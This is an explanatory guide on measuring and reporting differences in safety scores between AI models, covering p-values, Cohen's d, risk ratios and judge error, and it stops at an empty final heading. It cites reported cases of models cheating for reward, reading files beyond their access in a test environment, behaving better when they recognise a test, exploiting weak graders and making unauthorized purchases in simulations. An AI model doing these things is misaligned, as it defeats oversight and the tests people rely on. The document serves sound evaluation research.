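# How to report how much safer one AI model is than another: effect sizes for safety score distributions

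## What safety scores are, and why a significant difference can be small

A safety evaluation puts an AI model through a set of prompts or simulated situations. A judge, which may be a person or another AI model, gives each response or session a harm score, a number for how harmful the model's behavior was. All the harm scores that one model receives on an evaluation make up its score distribution. When two models take the same evaluation, a significance test checks whether their distributions differ by more than luck in the sampling would produce. An effect size measures how large the difference is. People often treat the result of a significance test as a measure of how much the models differ, and this mistake is easier to make with large evaluations.

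### Four kinds of score

The simplest score is pass or fail. The judge marks each response 1 if the model did the harmful thing and 0 if it did not, and the average of these marks is the failure rate. Anthropic tracked several such rates while training its Claude models. A system card is the document in which a developer reports how it tested a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with different safeguards, includes a rate for cheating that earned reward in training. On a large family of coding tasks, this rate was about 0.06% of episodes for Mythos 5.1, compared with 0.12% to 0.44% for earlier Claude models. Attempts to cheat were far more common. On the tasks that Mythos 5.1 shared with the most recent models, the judge flagged attempts in roughly 20% to 28% of episodes for every model. A failure rate is therefore hard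 to interpret without knowing what counted as a failure.

Severity levels carry more information. A judge might give 0 to a harmless response and 4 to one that offers complete, usable help with something terrible. The levels are ordered but not necessarily evenly spaced, so the step from 3 to 4 may cover far more harm than the step from 0 to 1. The third kind of score, a rating from 1 to 10, has the same problem. People average these ratings more readily because ten levels look more like an evenly spaced scale than five do, but an 8 doesn't necessarily mean twice the harm of a 4.

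The fourth kind comes from a classifier, a model that sorts text into harmful and harmless and outputs a probability between 0 and 1. A probability of 0.99 means the classifier puts the response in the harmful class with near certainty, but the response could still be a mild insult.

Picking a threshold turns a rating into a pass-or-fail score. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how Anthropic did this in its card for Claude Mythos 5.2. A judge rated test transcripts from 1 to 10 on whether the model internally treated the situation as a test and let that shape a choice. Anthropic published the share of transcripts that scored 6 or higher: 43% for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Claude Opus 5. The threshold makes sense because 6 is where the judge has to connect the awareness to something the model did.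 But readers can't work out from the 43% how many transcripts scored 6 and how many scored 10.

Safety scores also differ in whether a higher number means safer or more harmful. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 uses a harmless response rate, where higher is better, and reports a slightly lower rate for Opus 5.5 than for Opus 5 on single requests. From here on, higher always means more harmful, so a harmless response rate of 98% becomes a failure rate of 2%, and Opus 5.5 has a slightly higher failure rate than Opus 5 on those requests.

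### A score distribution at full size: Anthropic's behavioral audit

In Anthropic's automated behavioral audit, an investigator model uses a short scenario description to set up a situation for the model under study. It writes the system prompt (the standing instructions a model gets before a conversation), plays the user, supplies tools, and can rewind the conversation and try again. Some scenarios are attempts at misuse, some are temptations to misbehave, and some are routine work. A judge model then reads the transcript and scores it on several dozen dimensions, including deceiving the user, helping with fraud, and getting around a step that needs human approval.

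For the card on Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic ran about 4,100 of these sessions per model, from a list of about 2,100 scenarios. Two investigator models, Claude Mythos 5 and a variant of it without safeguards, each ran the conversation scenarios once. Mythos 5 also judged the sessions. Each model therefore has up to 4,100 scores on each dimension, but the published charts show only their average and a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in 95% of repeated studies.

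On the broadest dimension, misaligned behavior, the company calls Mythos 5.1 a "slight regression" from Opus 5 and an improvement on Mythos 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. It could have reported an effect size instead of the word "slight". The size of the difference is also hard to judge from the charts at a glance, because many of them cut off the vertical axis below the maximum score of 10. This makes small gaps visible but also makes them look large.

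The judge scores every transcript on nearly every dimension, so even a session on personal finance gets a score for harmful sexual content. Anthropic warns that the average on a dimension therefore depends heavily on how many scenarios gave the behavior a chance to appear, and that scores are "valuable primarily for comparing models."

A made-up example shows how strong this dilution can be. Suppose that only one scenario in twenty gives a model an opportunity to commit fraud, and that the model averages 5 in those scenarios and scores 1 in all others. Its overall average is 1.2. A second model that averages 3 where fraud is possible, and also scores 1 elsewhere, has an overall average of 1.1 (author's calculation). In the scenarios where fraud is possible, the second model exceeds a score of 1 by half as much as the first, but their overall averages differ by only 0.1 points.

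The audit has kept its basic design, but its size and content have changed. An earlier version, described in the outside summary *Automated Behavioral Audit*, had 2,300 sessions per model from about 1,150 scenarios, roughly half the size of the audit for Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 came out three weeks after Mythos 5.1, and its audit was nearly the same size, with roughly 2,000 scenarios according to Franzen (2026) in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*. However, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) announces broader alignment tests, with longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios modeled on real incidents. The audit still has its own section in the November card for Mythos 5.2, which Mowshowitz (2026) reviews part by part in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Because the averages depend on the mix of scenarios, a difference between scores in two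 cards can come from a change in the test as easily as from a change in the model.

### Median, quantiles and the cumulative distribution

An average is often an odd summary of safety scores, because most sessions score at the bottom of the scale and a few score far above it. Here are twenty invented sessions with scores distributed this way. No session scored 5, 7, 8 or 10.

| Harm score | Sessions | Share at or below this score | Share above it |
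|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 55% | 45% |
| 2 | 4 | 75% | 25% |
| 3 | 2 | 85% | 15% |
| 4 | 1 | 90% | 10% |
| 6 | 1 | 95% | 5% |
| 9 | 1 | 100% | 0% |

The third column is the cumulative distribution, which gives the share of sessions at or below each score. It contains all the information in the scores except which session got which score.

A quantile is the lowest score at which the same column reaches a chosen share, so the 90% quantile here is 4 and the 95% quantile is 6. The median is the 50% quantile, the middle of the sorted scores. Here it is 1, and the average is 2.2. The average is much more sensitive to very high scores than the median is. If all nine sessions above 1 had scored 10, the average would rise to 5.05, and the median would still be 1.

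The last column gives the chance that a session exceeds a given level of harm, which is usually what a safety reader wants to know. Anthropic's "share at 6 or higher" is one entry in such a column. In this table it would be 10%, the share above 5. The share above 4 is also 10% because no session scored 5.

### What a p-value measures

Suppose two models have different average scores on the audit. The usual significance test assumes that the averages would be the same over an unlimited number of sessions. The p-value is the probability, under that assumption, of a gap at least as large as the one observed. By convention, a difference is "statistically significant" if its p-value is below 0.05. The p-value is not the probability that the two models are equally safe, and it does not measure how far apart they are.

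Three things go into the p-value of a difference in averages: the gap, the spread of the scores, and the number of sessions. The spread enters as the standard deviation, roughly the typical distance of a score from its average. If both models have standard deviation *s* and *n* independent sessions each, the standard error of the gap, its typical wobble from one run of the evaluation to the next, is

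*s* × √(2/*n*)

and the gap becomes significant once it is about 1.96 times as large as that. Take a standard deviation of 1, which is an assumption and not a published figure, and 4,100 sessions per model. The standard error is then about 0.022, and any gap above about 0.043 points is significant. The next table keeps the gap fixed at 0.05 points on the ten-point scale and changes only the number of sessions (author's calculations).

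| Sessions per model | p-value for a gap of 0.05 points | Smallest significant gap |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| 1,000 | 0.26 | 0.088 |
| 4,100 | 0.024 | 0.043 |
| 41,000 | below one in a billion | 0.014 |

The models are the same in every row. Nothing about their safety changes between a p-value of 0.72 and one below one in a billion; somebody has paid for more sessions. With an audit of Anthropic's size, "significantly safer" can mean a twentieth of a point. (The audit's sessions are not fully independent, since two of them often start from one scenario, and the right interval for such scores takes more care.)

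*Section 4b*, an outside summary of the system card for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, describes a bias of under 0.2 points on a ten-point scale as marginal, and a gap of 0.05 points is a quarter of that. The comparison is imperfect because that bias concerned something different, how kindly a model rates transcripts it believes Claude wrote. The dilution described above also means that a small average gap can include serious harm. Over 4,100 sessions, a gap of 0.05 points adds up to 205 points of harm score. That could be 205 sessions that each scored one point worse, which would concern few people, or about 23 sessions that went from 1 to 10. Neither the p-value nor the gap in averages shows which of these happened.

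A difference can also be large but not significant, if the evaluation was too small to detect it. With 50 sessions per model and the same standard deviation, a gap of 0.3 points, six times the one in the table, would not be significant (author's calculation). Anthropic notes that Opus 5.5 scored slightly worse than Opus 5 on election integrity but "within the margin of error." If that margin was wide, the true difference could still be large.

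### Three things that "safer" can mean

Even with unlimited sessions and no sampling error, someone would still have to say what "safer" means. Three invented models answer the same ten prompts, with these harm scores:

| | Prompts 1 to 7 | Prompt 8 | Prompt 9 | Prompt 10 | Average | Scores of 8 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 each | 9 | 9 | 9 | 3.4 | 3 |
| Model B | 2 each | 2 | 2 | 9 | 2.7 | 1 |
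| Model C | 3 each | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.0 | 0 |

Any of the three models could truthfully be called the safest, depending on the measure. Model B has the lowest average score, Model A gives a safer response than each of the others on seven out of ten prompts, and Model C has no severe failures.

Which sense to use depends on the harm. The average suits harms that add up, such as many small falsehoods told to many users, but it assumes that the scale is evenly spaced. If a 9 is actually a hundred times as bad as a 3, then Model C does less harm on average than Model B, regardless of their average scores. Counting the prompts on which each model does better requires only that the judge can tell which of two responses is worse. But it counts a narrow win as much as a wide one, which is why Model A ranks first despite three severe failures. For harms such as help with a biological weapon, where even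 one success may be unacceptable, severe failures matter most, and a model with fewer of them may well be the better choice even if it is a little worse on everyday prompts.

A real model can be safer in one of these senses and less safe in another. Anthropic described Mythos Preview as its best-aligned model to date by a significant margin and, in the same card, as probably posing the greatest alignment-related risk of any model it had released. The explanation in *Section 4a*, another part of the outside summary, is that a more capable model acts badly less often but can do more harm when it does.

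Severe failures are also the hardest of the three to measure. An outside partner testing Fable 5.1 saw it exploit a flaw in the test environment to read files it should not have been able to access. Anthropic rates that incident as low in severity, but it happened in one of thousands of trials, and a severe failure could be just as rare. If one session in 4,100 went from 1 to 10, the average would rise by about 0.002 points, a twentieth of the difference required for statistical significance under the assumptions above (author's calculation). Anthropic acknowledges that some behaviors are too rare for any feasible number of audit sessions to characterize well, and regards this as an inherent limitation of behavioral evaluations.

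## Checking that the two models' scores can be compared

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that when the company calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means that the model scored better on a set of evaluations that someone built. The difference between two such scores depends on both the models and how the evaluators tested them, and an effect size cannot separate the two. The evaluator therefore has to check the test conditions before calculating an effect size.

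Both models should answer the same prompts, with the same number of attempts at each. They should run with the same safeguards switched on and the same settings, such as the system prompt and how randomly the model picks its words. The same judge should score both models, using the same rule for what counts as harmful.

Even scores in a single document can be impossible to compare directly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares that model with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The main tests of harmful requests ran without the finished product's additional safeguards, but the tests for users under 18 ran with the protections for that age group in place, so failure rates from the two sets of tests are not comparable. Comparing scores from different cards is riskier still. OpenAI warns that its policies, graders and datasets change over time, and that scores from earlier cards are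 generally not comparable with the latest ones. The safest remedy is to rerun the older model on the new test.

### Two conditions for a meaningful comparison

Researchers who study jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to comply with harmful requests, usually report an attack success rate. This is the share of harmful goals the attacker achieved, so it is the attacked model's failure rate. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many published comparisons of these rates don't support the conclusions people draw from them.

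Their argument starts from the fact that an observed rate only estimates an underlying quantity, and a claim about safety is about the underlying quantities. In their example, a medical study compares three-year survival under the standard treatment with two-year survival under a new one. Even if both figures were accurate and the difference highly significant, the comparison would not be evidence that the new treatment is better.

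Chouldechova and colleagues say a comparison is meaningful if it meets two conditions. The first is conceptual coherence, which means that the underlying quantities are worth comparing. To check this, an evaluator writes down which harmful goals the test is meant to represent, what the attacker is allowed to do, what counts as success, and how several attempts at one goal combine into a single result. The second is measurement validity, which means that each observed rate accurately measures what it is supposed to estimate. This can fail because the judge makes mistakes or because the prompts aren't really harmful. In a published set of 160 "harmful" prompts, they found one that asks for tips on using adult dating apps. They considered only one of the ten prompts about political activities a clear violation of OpenAI's policy. A model can look safer on prompts like these just by refusing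 harmless requests.

Their main example of incoherence concerns the number of attempts. An earlier study had compared two jailbreak methods on the same model, Llama 2 13B Chat, and reported success rates of 0.89 and 0.31. For the method that scored 0.89, the researchers had collected 392 responses to each prompt and judged the most promising one. For the other they had judged a single response. If a prompt has only a 1% chance of producing a harmful response on each attempt, the chance of at least one in 392 attempts is

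1 − (1 − 0.01)³⁹² ≈ 0.98

The method that scored 0.89 may still be better, but the comparison can't show it. Chouldechova and colleagues repeated each of those 160 prompts 50 times on the smaller Llama 2 7B Chat, without any jailbreak. For 83% of the prompts, at least one response counted as harmful. In the study that introduced the prompts, the most successful of 17 jailbreak methods had reached 88%, although with a slightly different judge.

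The same problem arises when the attack stays fixed and the models differ, and giving both models equal attempts doesn't fully solve it. Suppose that Model X has a 1% chance of failing on every attempt at every prompt, while Model Y always fails on 5% of the prompts and never on the rest (author's calculation):

| Attempts per prompt | Model X: prompts with a failure | Model Y: prompts with a failure |
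|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 5% |
| 100 | 63% | 5% |

Model X is safer against someone who asks once, and Model Y is safer against someone who keeps trying. An evaluator should therefore choose the number of attempts to match the attacker they are worried about, or report results for several numbers of attempts. OpenAI reports several in its tests with multi-turn attackers. With a budget of *n* attempts, the model passes only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all *n*. These attackers adapt to the model's answers, so the two models don't see identical prompts, but the attacker and its budget must be the same for both.

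### How much settings and software can move a score

Evaluators also choose how to word the instructions around a question and how to turn the model's output into a score, and papers often don't report these choices. *SafetyRepro* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) measured how much they matter. It tested three small open models, versions of Qwen, Mistral and Yi with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on five benchmarks covering truthfulness, social bias, hate speech and needless refusals. It varied the prompt template, the randomness of the output, the number of worked examples in the prompt, and the scoring method, for a total of 612 combinations of model, benchmark and settings. One scoring method extracted an answer from the model's text, and the other compared the probabilities the model assigned to a fixed list of answers.

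On every benchmark, the ranking of at least one pair of models depended on the settings. For one pair on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, 23 of the 48 settings (48%) gave the less common ranking. On XSTest, which measures needless refusals, all six possible rankings of the three models occurred. The reversals on TruthfulQA were partly due to mixing scoring methods. With only the settings that scored written answers, the share giving the less common ranking fell to 36%, and with only those that compared probabilities, no pair changed places.

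Both models ran under identical settings in each of these comparisons. Matching the settings is therefore necessary but not enough, because which model does better can depend on which reasonable settings the evaluator chooses. Fixing the settings before seeing any results at least prevents the evaluator from picking favorable ones. Running several reasonable settings and reporting how many support the conclusion is more informative.

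The choice of software can matter just as much. Li and colleagues also ran one of the models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, through three widely used evaluation packages with the same nominal settings. Its scores differed by up to 21.7 percentage points on TruthfulQA and 22.7 on BBQ, a test of social bias. The packages measured different things under the same benchmark name, and each drew its own sample of 300 questions. A 20-point gap between two models scored with different packages may therefore come entirely from the software.

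The study tested only small models, and in the main experiment they ran in a compressed form that fits on consumer hardware. It included no jailbreak tests and used hand-chosen settings. It is unclear how often a verdict between two much larger models would flip.

### When the judge makes more mistakes on one model

Using the same judge for both models doesn't guarantee that it treats them equally. A judge can miss a harmful response or raise a false alarm over a harmless one. If the true failure rate is *a*, the failure rate that the judge reports will on average be

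(share of harmful responses caught) × *a* + (share of harmless responses flagged) × (1 − *a*)

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show that two systems' scores may not be comparable even if the judge is equally accurate on both. In their example, both systems fail half the time and the judge classifies 80% of each system's responses correctly, but the measured failure rates are 46% and 60%. This happens if the judge flags 76% of the harmful responses and 16% of the harmless ones for the first system, and 90% of the harmful responses and 30% of the harmless ones for the second (author's calculation).

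Suppose a judge catches 90% of an older model's harmful responses but only 60% of a newer model's, perhaps because the newer model phrases harmful content more carefully. The judge also flags 5% of each model's harmless responses. The older model truly fails on 20% of prompts, so its measured failure rate is 0.90 × 20% + 0.05 × 80% = 22%. The next table compares the two models at three possible true failure rates for the newer one (author's calculations).

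| Newer model's true failure rate | Its measured failure rate | True difference from the older model | Measured difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 13.8% | 4 points safer | 8.2 points safer |
| 20% | 16.0% | none | 6 points safer |
| 24% | 18.2% | 4 points less safe | 3.8 points safer |

In the top row, the improvement measured by the judge is twice the real one. In the bottom row, the judge's scores show an improvement even though the newer model got worse. The newer model could fail on as many as 30% of prompts and still look slightly safer than the older one. Using more prompts would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

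If the evaluator knows the judge's error rates for each model, the formula can run backwards:

true failure rate = (measured rate − share of harmless flagged) ÷ (share of harmful caught − share of harmless flagged)

For the newer model in the top row, this gives (13.8% − 5%) ÷ (60% − 5%) = 16%, as it should. To estimate the error rates, people have to label a sample of each model's responses, including responses that the judge passed as harmless, to find the harmful ones it missed. The correction becomes unstable when the judge is poor, because it then divides by a number close to zero.

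There is good evidence that judges' errors vary between models. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn et al., 2026) compared four automated judges with human labels on 6,642 responses from four open models under five kinds of attack. In a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, the judges did little better than chance. One judge correctly labeled only about 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's responses to plain harmful requests, but about 58% of those from a larger Gemma model. Adjusting the threshold at which a judge calls a response harmful didn't fix the problem. Neither did combining several judges, which sometimes agreed almost unanimously on the wrong label.

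Those accuracy figures would probably be higher on a complete evaluation. To save effort, the researchers had people label only responses that another automated judge had flagged as harmful, which removed most of the easy refusals. The study therefore also can't measure how much harm that first judge missed. The 13-point difference between the two models is more relevant here than the "coin flip" of the title.

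Differences in style between two models may bias a judge's scores. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) asked 11 judge models which of two responses was safer, using 2,303 pairs of responses to 576 prompts. Adding an apology to the start of every response from one model, with nothing else changed, moved the share of comparisons that model won by up to 15 percentage points. Most judges favored the apology, though one, Command R, moved 8 points in the other direction. The order of the two responses had a larger effect, up to 29 points, so an evaluator who uses this kind of judge should run each pair in both orders. The paper also reports a 98% preference for apologies, but that figure comes from an artificial test in which the two responses were otherwise identical. These judges date from 2024, and newer ones may be less affected. But models differ in how often they apologize,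 and one that apologizes and then gives harmful help anyway could be scored as safer than it is.

Changing the judge can reverse which model appears safer. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a published attack whose measured success rate was 24% against Claude Haiku and 40% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a judge based on fixed rules. With a judge based on ChatGPT, the rates were 64% and 36%. They recommend reporting the judge's error rates separately for each model.

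### Prompts chosen because an older model failed them

Developers like to test a new model on the prompts that the old one failed, to see whether they fixed those failures. But part of the new model's advantage on such a test comes from how they chose the prompts. If two models each fail 100 of the same 1,000 prompts, with 50 failures in common, both have a failure rate of 10%. On the 100 prompts that the older model failed, however, its failure rate is 100% and the newer model's is 50%. Testing on the newer model's failures would reverse the result (author's calculation). The bias would be smaller if the older model had failed some of the prompts by chance and passed them on a second run, but it would usually not disappear.

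OpenAI says that it built its main benchmarks of difficult conversations around cases its existing models did not yet handle well, and that the error rates don't represent average use. For its fixed set of jailbreak prompts, it instructed attacker models to defeat past GPT models, and for that reason it calls the lower refusal rates of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 Thinking on this set "expected". Half of these prompts came from an attacker that played no part in producing Astra's training data. This is a good check on whether Astra merely learned to refuse familiar attacks, but it doesn't remove the selection effect, because these prompts were also written to defeat the older models.

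A large gap on such a test shows that the new model handles many known failures better, but not how much safer it is overall, because prompts that only the new model fails had little chance of getting into the test. To measure the overall difference, an evaluator needs to choose prompts without regard to either model's answers, or search for new failures in both models with equal effort.

### Models that recognize a test

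A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use, and the test will then underestimate harm. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), the blogger peralice gave two Anthropic models a task that offered a tempting opportunity to cheat, both with and without an opening line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark.

| | Fable 5.1 cheated | Fable 5.2 cheated | Difference |
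|---|---|---|---|
| Without the line | 57% | 34% | 23 points |
| With the line | 53% | 7% | 46 points |

One sentence doubled the newer model's advantage. This was a single task, and peralice calls the work very tentative. But Fable 5.2 also cheated less across a benchmark of such temptations, at about 10% compared with 30% for Claude Opus 5.5. It still seemed to exploit weak graders about as often as Opus 5.5 did, so some of its apparent honesty may be skill at spotting traps.

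Awareness of being tested probably doesn't lower every model's score by the same amount, so the difference between two models' scores may be wrong. *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?* describes an experiment that made several open models more or less aware of being tested by adjusting their internal activity. The effect on safety was significant and differed from model to model. In Anthropic's behavioral audit, awareness also shaped Mythos 5.2's choices more often than Mythos 5.1's. But cheema points out that Anthropic says little or nothing about whether this awareness made Mythos 5.2 behave better or worse, or by how much, so readers don't know how to adjust the scores.

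Tests can also make a model look less safe than it is in real use. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six models' behavior in OpenAI's safety tests with their behavior in similar situations in real use. The tests involved long tasks in which the model ran into a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six models did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for improved its results substantially, and giving it a false purpose made them worse. The gap was largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrong. A model can therefore look less safe than another because it misunderstood the test.

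A comparison between models that recognize tests is still evidence about how they behave under test conditions. Harmful behavior in a test is harder to dismiss than good behavior. For example, Fable 5.1 cheated in more than half of its runs even when the prompt announced a benchmark. An evaluator can learn more by running both models with and without such an announcement and publishing the difference between the models in each condition. If the two differences are similar, announcing the test doesn't favor either model, although both may have recognized the test without the announcement. Prompts taken from real use give a model fewer clues that it is being tested. OpenAI's method in *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* replays real conversations from a recent deployment, with identifying details removed, using the new model in place of the old one. This also helps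 with selecting prompts, as long as the developer doesn't pick out the conversations that went badly.

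## Differences in average score and in failure rate

The simplest effect size for two models tested on the same questions under the same conditions is the difference between their results. For ratings and severity levels, most reports subtract one model's average score from the other's. For pass-or-fail scores, they compare failure rates by subtracting or dividing, and the choice can change how impressive a result looks.

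### The difference in averages

The raw mean difference is the older model's average harm score minus the newer model's, in points on the judge's scale, so a positive number means that the newer model is safer. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) compared OpenAI's GPT models on emotionally difficult conversations, using ten-point ratings on which higher was better. If harm is counted as points lost from a perfect 10, GPT-4o averaged 1.97 on detecting a crisis in mental health conversations and GPT-5-mini averaged 1.05, which makes the newer model 0.92 points safer. GPT-5-mini's advice, however, was 0.51 points less safe on average. The drop was much larger in some scenarios, such as one about panic attacks, where it was about two points.

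Like any average, the mean difference assumes an evenly spaced scale. Suppose two invented models each give 100 responses, scored for severity from 0 to 4. Model P gives 16 responses at level 1 and the rest at 0, for an average of 0.16. Model Q gives three responses at level 4 and the rest at 0, for an average of 0.12. Model Q looks safer, but if a level-4 response does a hundred times the harm of a level-1 response, Model Q does almost 19 times as much harm as Model P (author's calculation).

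*Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that collecting more responses doesn't solve this. It recommends the many-facet Rasch model, a statistical model that estimates the spacing between levels from the data and adjusts for strict and lenient judges. However, that spacing describes how judges use the levels, which may have little to do with how much damage a level-4 response does. To report average harm, an evaluator has to choose and publish a weight for each level. A simpler precaution is to report the share of responses at or above each level, much as *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) recommends in its reporting standard for averaged AI-judge scores. The share at level 1 or higher would be 16% for Model P and 3% for Model Q, and the share at level 4 would be 0% for P and 3% for Q.

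The size of a mean difference also depends on which judge scores the conversations. *CoMPASS* (2026), which tests whether models encourage users to form one-sided attachments to them, used two judges. The main judge's scores averaged 0.60, while those of the second judge, which rarely gave a 0, averaged 1.26. The researchers made 24 comparisons between a model's average score in test conversations and its average in control conversations, and in seven of them the two judges disagreed about which average was higher. But the judges agreed almost perfectly on how the models ranked, so *CoMPASS* presents the ranking as its main finding and the effect sizes as specific to its main judge. Likewise, a difference of 0.3 points between two models may not mean the same thing when it comes from a different judge.

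### Cohen's d

Cohen's *d* is the mean difference divided by the typical spread of the scores. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (2025) gives the usual formula:

*d* = (mean₁ − mean₂) ÷ *s*

*s* = √[((*n*₁ − 1)*s*₁² + (*n*₂ − 1)*s*₂²) ÷ (*n*₁ + *n*₂ − 2)]

Here *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the two models' standard deviations and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are their numbers of scores. By convention, a *d* of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. Because the units cancel, people use *d* to compare results from tests with different scales. Unlike a p-value, *d* doesn't look stronger just because the evaluation is larger.

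However, *d* can rank improvements in safety scores in the wrong order. Most scores are at the bottom of the scale, so the spread depends mainly on the few higher ones. Here are two invented improvements on a scale from 1 to 10, with equal numbers of scores for each model (author's calculations).

| Improvement | Mean difference | Pooled standard deviation | Cohen's *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses scoring 10 fall from 2% to 1%; all others score 1 | 0.09 | 1.09 | 0.08 |
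| Responses scoring 2 fall from 15% to 5%; all others score 1 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.34 |

The first developer halved the number of worst-case responses, but its *d* is well below "small", while the second developer gets a *d* four times as large for removing some trivial lapses. The mean differences are nearly equal, but *d* divides them by the spread, and a score of 10 adds far more to the spread than a score of 2 does. Removing rare, severe failures therefore looks unimportant when measured by *d*.

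When scores barely vary, *d* can become very large. *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (2026), a study of capabilities, not safety, reports a *d* of 10.98 for one model whose score rose from 0.525 to 0.866 when its prompt included worked examples. Without examples, the model failed in almost the same way every time, so the formula divided by a number close to zero. The paper advises against treating 10.98 as precise. A safety test on which both models nearly always score 1 could also produce a very large *d* from a trivial difference.

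*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineering and computing researchers, says that natural units are usually easier to interpret than *d*. A stronger reason to use natural units for safety scores is that the mix of scenarios changes the spread of the scores, and therefore *d*. An evaluator who reports *d* should also publish each model's average and standard deviation.

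### A small d and 24 failed calls

Zolfaghari (2026), in *Cross-Platform Evaluation of Large Language Model Safety in Pediatric Consultations*, compared how safely three open models answered 300 questions from worried parents, some real and some invented. Automated rules gave each answer up to 15 points for safe behavior, such as recommending a doctor or avoiding a definite diagnosis. Subtracting these points from 15 gives a harm score, which averages 4.64 for Llama-3.1-8B and 5.30 for the much larger Llama-3.3-70B. Zolfaghari reports a Cohen's *d* of 0.225 for this difference of 0.66 points (p = 0.0001) and concludes that the smaller model is safer.

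The formula above gives a *d* of about 0.27 from the published standard deviations. The reported 0.225 fits a different version, which divides by the standard deviation of the question-by-question differences. The choice makes little difference here, but both versions are legitimate and both are called Cohen's *d*, so a report should say which one it uses.

The bigger problem is that 24 of the larger model's 300 answers are missing because the service running it had hit its usage limits. Zolfaghari gave each of these the worst possible score and called this conservative. This is cautious when claiming that the larger model is safe, but it favors the claim that the smaller model is safer. On the 276 questions it did answer, the larger model averaged a harm score of 4.46, lower than the smaller model's 4.64 on all 300 (author's calculation from the published averages). To tie on those 276,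 the smaller model would need to have averaged 6.75 on the other 24, which is very unlikely because Zolfaghari found no link between the failed calls and the kind of question.

The missing answers also account for most of the larger model's spread. Its standard deviation is 3.17 with them and about 1.4 without them. Without them, *d* is roughly 0.13 in the larger model's favor (author's calculations). The paper says that excluding the failed calls didn't change its conclusions, but its own averages contradict this for the comparison between the two Llama models. The reported *d* is not sound evidence about how safely the models answer, because it reflects both the models' behavior and a provider's usage limits, and readers can't tell this from the label "small".

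### Four ways to compare failure rates

*Choosing effect measures and computing estimates of effect* (Higgins, Li and Deeks, 2023), a chapter of a handbook for reviewing medical trials, lists four common measures for outcomes that either happen or don't. All four can also be used to compare failure rates.

The risk difference is one model's failure rate minus the other's, and the risk ratio is the first rate divided by the second. The odds ratio is one model's odds of failing divided by the other's, where the odds are the chance of failing divided by the chance of not failing. The fourth measure, which doctors call the number needed to treat, is 1 divided by the risk difference. For AI models, it is the number of tasks someone has to move from the worse model to the better one to prevent one failure on average.

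OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra provides a good example. OpenAI placed Astra and older models in simulated workplaces with email, web browsing and project management software, and counted outcomes such as unauthorized purchases and leaked data. The instructions were often ambiguous, but every task could be completed safely. OpenAI ran the test with and without a confirmation policy, which is a set of instructions about when the model must stop and ask the user for approval. In the table, *p*₁ is the failure rate of GPT-5.6 Sol and *p*₂ is Astra's. The last four rows are this report's calculations.

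| Measure | Formula | Without the policy | With the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sol's failure rate | *p*₁ | 18.8% | 8.0% |
| Astra's failure rate | *p*₂ | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Risk difference | *p*₁ − *p*₂ | 15.4 points | 5.0 points |
| Risk ratio | *p*₁ ÷ *p*₂ | 5.5 | 2.7 |
| Odds ratio | [*p*₁ ÷ (1 − *p*₁)] ÷ [*p*₂ ÷ (1 − *p*₂)] | 6.6 | 2.8 |
| Tasks per failure avoided | 1 ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂) | 6.5 | 20 |

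Someone could use the first column to call Astra "5.5 times safer" and the second to call it "2.7 times safer". The policy cut Sol's failure rate by more than half but barely changed Astra's, probably because Astra already avoided most of the failures that the policy prevents. Users get the policy by default, so 2.7 is the better figure for them. The 5.5 figure is more relevant to a developer who builds an agent without the policy. OpenAI doesn't report the number of tasks behind these rates, so readers can't calculate a confidence interval for either ratio.

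The odds ratio is the easiest of the four to misread. It is close to the risk ratio when failures are rare and diverges from it as they become common, so the two differ more in the first column. Statistical software often reports odds ratios because logistic regression, a standard method for modeling yes-or-no outcomes, produces them. But "6.6 times the odds" does not mean "6.6 times as often", and *Clinically useful measures of effect in binary analyses of randomized trials* warns doctors against substituting one for the other. Safety reports can leave out the odds ratio. Neither the odds ratio nor the risk ratio has a finite value when the safer model has no failures, and *Beyond Simulations* (2026), which compares chatbots' answers to questions about suicide, marks the odds ratio as undefined in such cases.

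*Number Needed to Treat (or Harm)* recommends the fourth measure because it takes the underlying risk into account. For the same reason, it applies only where that risk is similar. OpenAI designed its workplace tasks to provoke failures. Suppose Sol fails on only 0.1% of a company's routine tasks and the ratio of 2.7 still holds. The company would then have to move 1,600 tasks to Astra to avoid one failure, not 20 (author's calculation). The ratio might not hold either, since one page of instructions halved it in OpenAI's test.

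### Why a report needs both a ratio and a difference

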